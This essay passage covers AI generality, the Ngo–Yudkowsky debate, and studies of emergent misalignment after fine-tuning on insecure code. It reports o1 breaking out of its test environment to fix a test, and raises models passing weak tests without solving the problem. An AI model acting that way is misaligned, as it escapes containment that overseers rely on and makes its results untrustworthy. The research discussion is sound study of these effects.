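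*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The case shows that a model may cross a boundary that people assumed would contain it if doing so helps with its task. A chess engine can't do this, because every action it can take is a legal chess move. The case doesn't show that o1 had aims beyond its task, since fixing the test served that task.

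### How much different skills have in common

In 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a system could become superhuman at useful work without also becoming able to do dangerous things. Ngo's case, reproduced in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* with comments from Yudkowsky and others, began with the history of games. He argued that the algorithm that mastered chess was essentially useless for real-world tasks, and that the programs that mastered Go and the video game StarCraft had to learn more flexibly but were nowhere near being able to do anything else. He expected AI to keep solving famous problems with less generality than people thought necessary, until after it was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of office work.

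Yudkowsky thought that useful skills have more in common than they appear to. People often propose an AI that would answer questions but not act. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for a car that can drive if it is red but not if it is blue, because whatever lets the AI answer questions would also let it act. An AI that only writes plans becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor, with little change to the AI itself.

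Yudkowsky did allow for some narrow achievements, writing in one comment that AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before it could end the world. Designing molecular machines that could be built from proteins would be different, because the result could change the world directly.

The training experiments described earlier don't clearly favour either side of this disagreement. Reinforcement learning on contest problems did little to raise the repository scores of Nvidia's models, even though contest programming and repository work both consist of writing code and so look like the red and blue cars. Surge AI's training on office work, which looks much less like software engineering, seems to have improved a model's repository work. Skills do transfer between tasks, but similarity of subject is a poor guide to how much. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's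 comparison, and also for anyone who hopes to keep an ability out of a system by avoiding tasks that resemble it.

These experiments measure only what extra training added to models that already had broad abilities, so a small gain from contest training does not mean the model can do little outside contests. GPT-5 would not be confined to contests even if all its contest practice had been useless for other work.

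Ngo worried more about AI trained through open-ended reinforcement learning than about AI trained on bounded tasks, but thought open-ended training was far off because real-world feedback is slow and rich artificial environments would be hard to create. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments, arguing that setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving it. Slow checking held back DeepSeek's training on repository work in early 2025, as Ngo's view would suggest. But by 2026 Surge AI was selling long office tasks and training models inside simulated companies, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. These environments are still closed domains, so training in them is not yet the open-ended kind that worried Ngo.

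Agents that can't finish very long projects today might be able to after a fairly small improvement, so it would be unwise to rely on those failures to limit what agents can do in the wider world. In a comment in the same document, Carl Shulman suggested that lower error rates at each step could have disproportionately large effects in programming, engineering and strategy. In the earlier example, an agent that got each requirement right 97% of the time completed only 5% of tasks with a hundred requirements. At 99.5% per requirement, it would complete 61%.

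### Training on insecure code

Training can change how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security weaknesses. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

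In the experiment, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. So neither coding practice nor exposure to insecure code was enough to cause the change. The models may have learned something closer to "give people harmful answers without telling them", which also applies outside programming.

Later studies have found the effect in many models and with other kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that change only a tiny part of the model. But it notes that the measured rate can vary substantially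 between judges scoring the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. The models' internal activity before the narrow training helped to predict how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it more brittle than earlier work had suggested. Differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples had at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

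One explanation is that the models already contain something like a harmful character, learned from the stories and arguments in their pretraining text, and that narrow training makes it more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by interfering with a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, they can remove the trait by calculating

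h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), because only the part of h along v is removed. The study removed a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning. Without this step, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, and with it none were. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned.

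This is strong evidence that these directions caused the misalignment in that model, but it is less clear that every case works the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between words, across separately fine-tuned models. Three of the five most important locations were the same in every model, but components in the same location don't necessarily do the same job. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still treats the cause as an open question.

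These findings are evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. A chess engine trained on bad moves would only play bad chess, because it has learned about nothing else. A language model has learned about people as well as code, so training it on one kind of code can change how it treats people.

None of this shows that contest training makes models harmful. Contests reward correct programs, which are more like the secure code in the comparison group. Problems with weak tests are more worrying, because a model could earn full credit for a program that fits the tests without solving the problem. The experiment proposed earlier, in which copies of one model practise different tasks, could check for such effects with little extra work. Researchers would ask every copy the same questions about ordinary life before and after training, and compare the answers.
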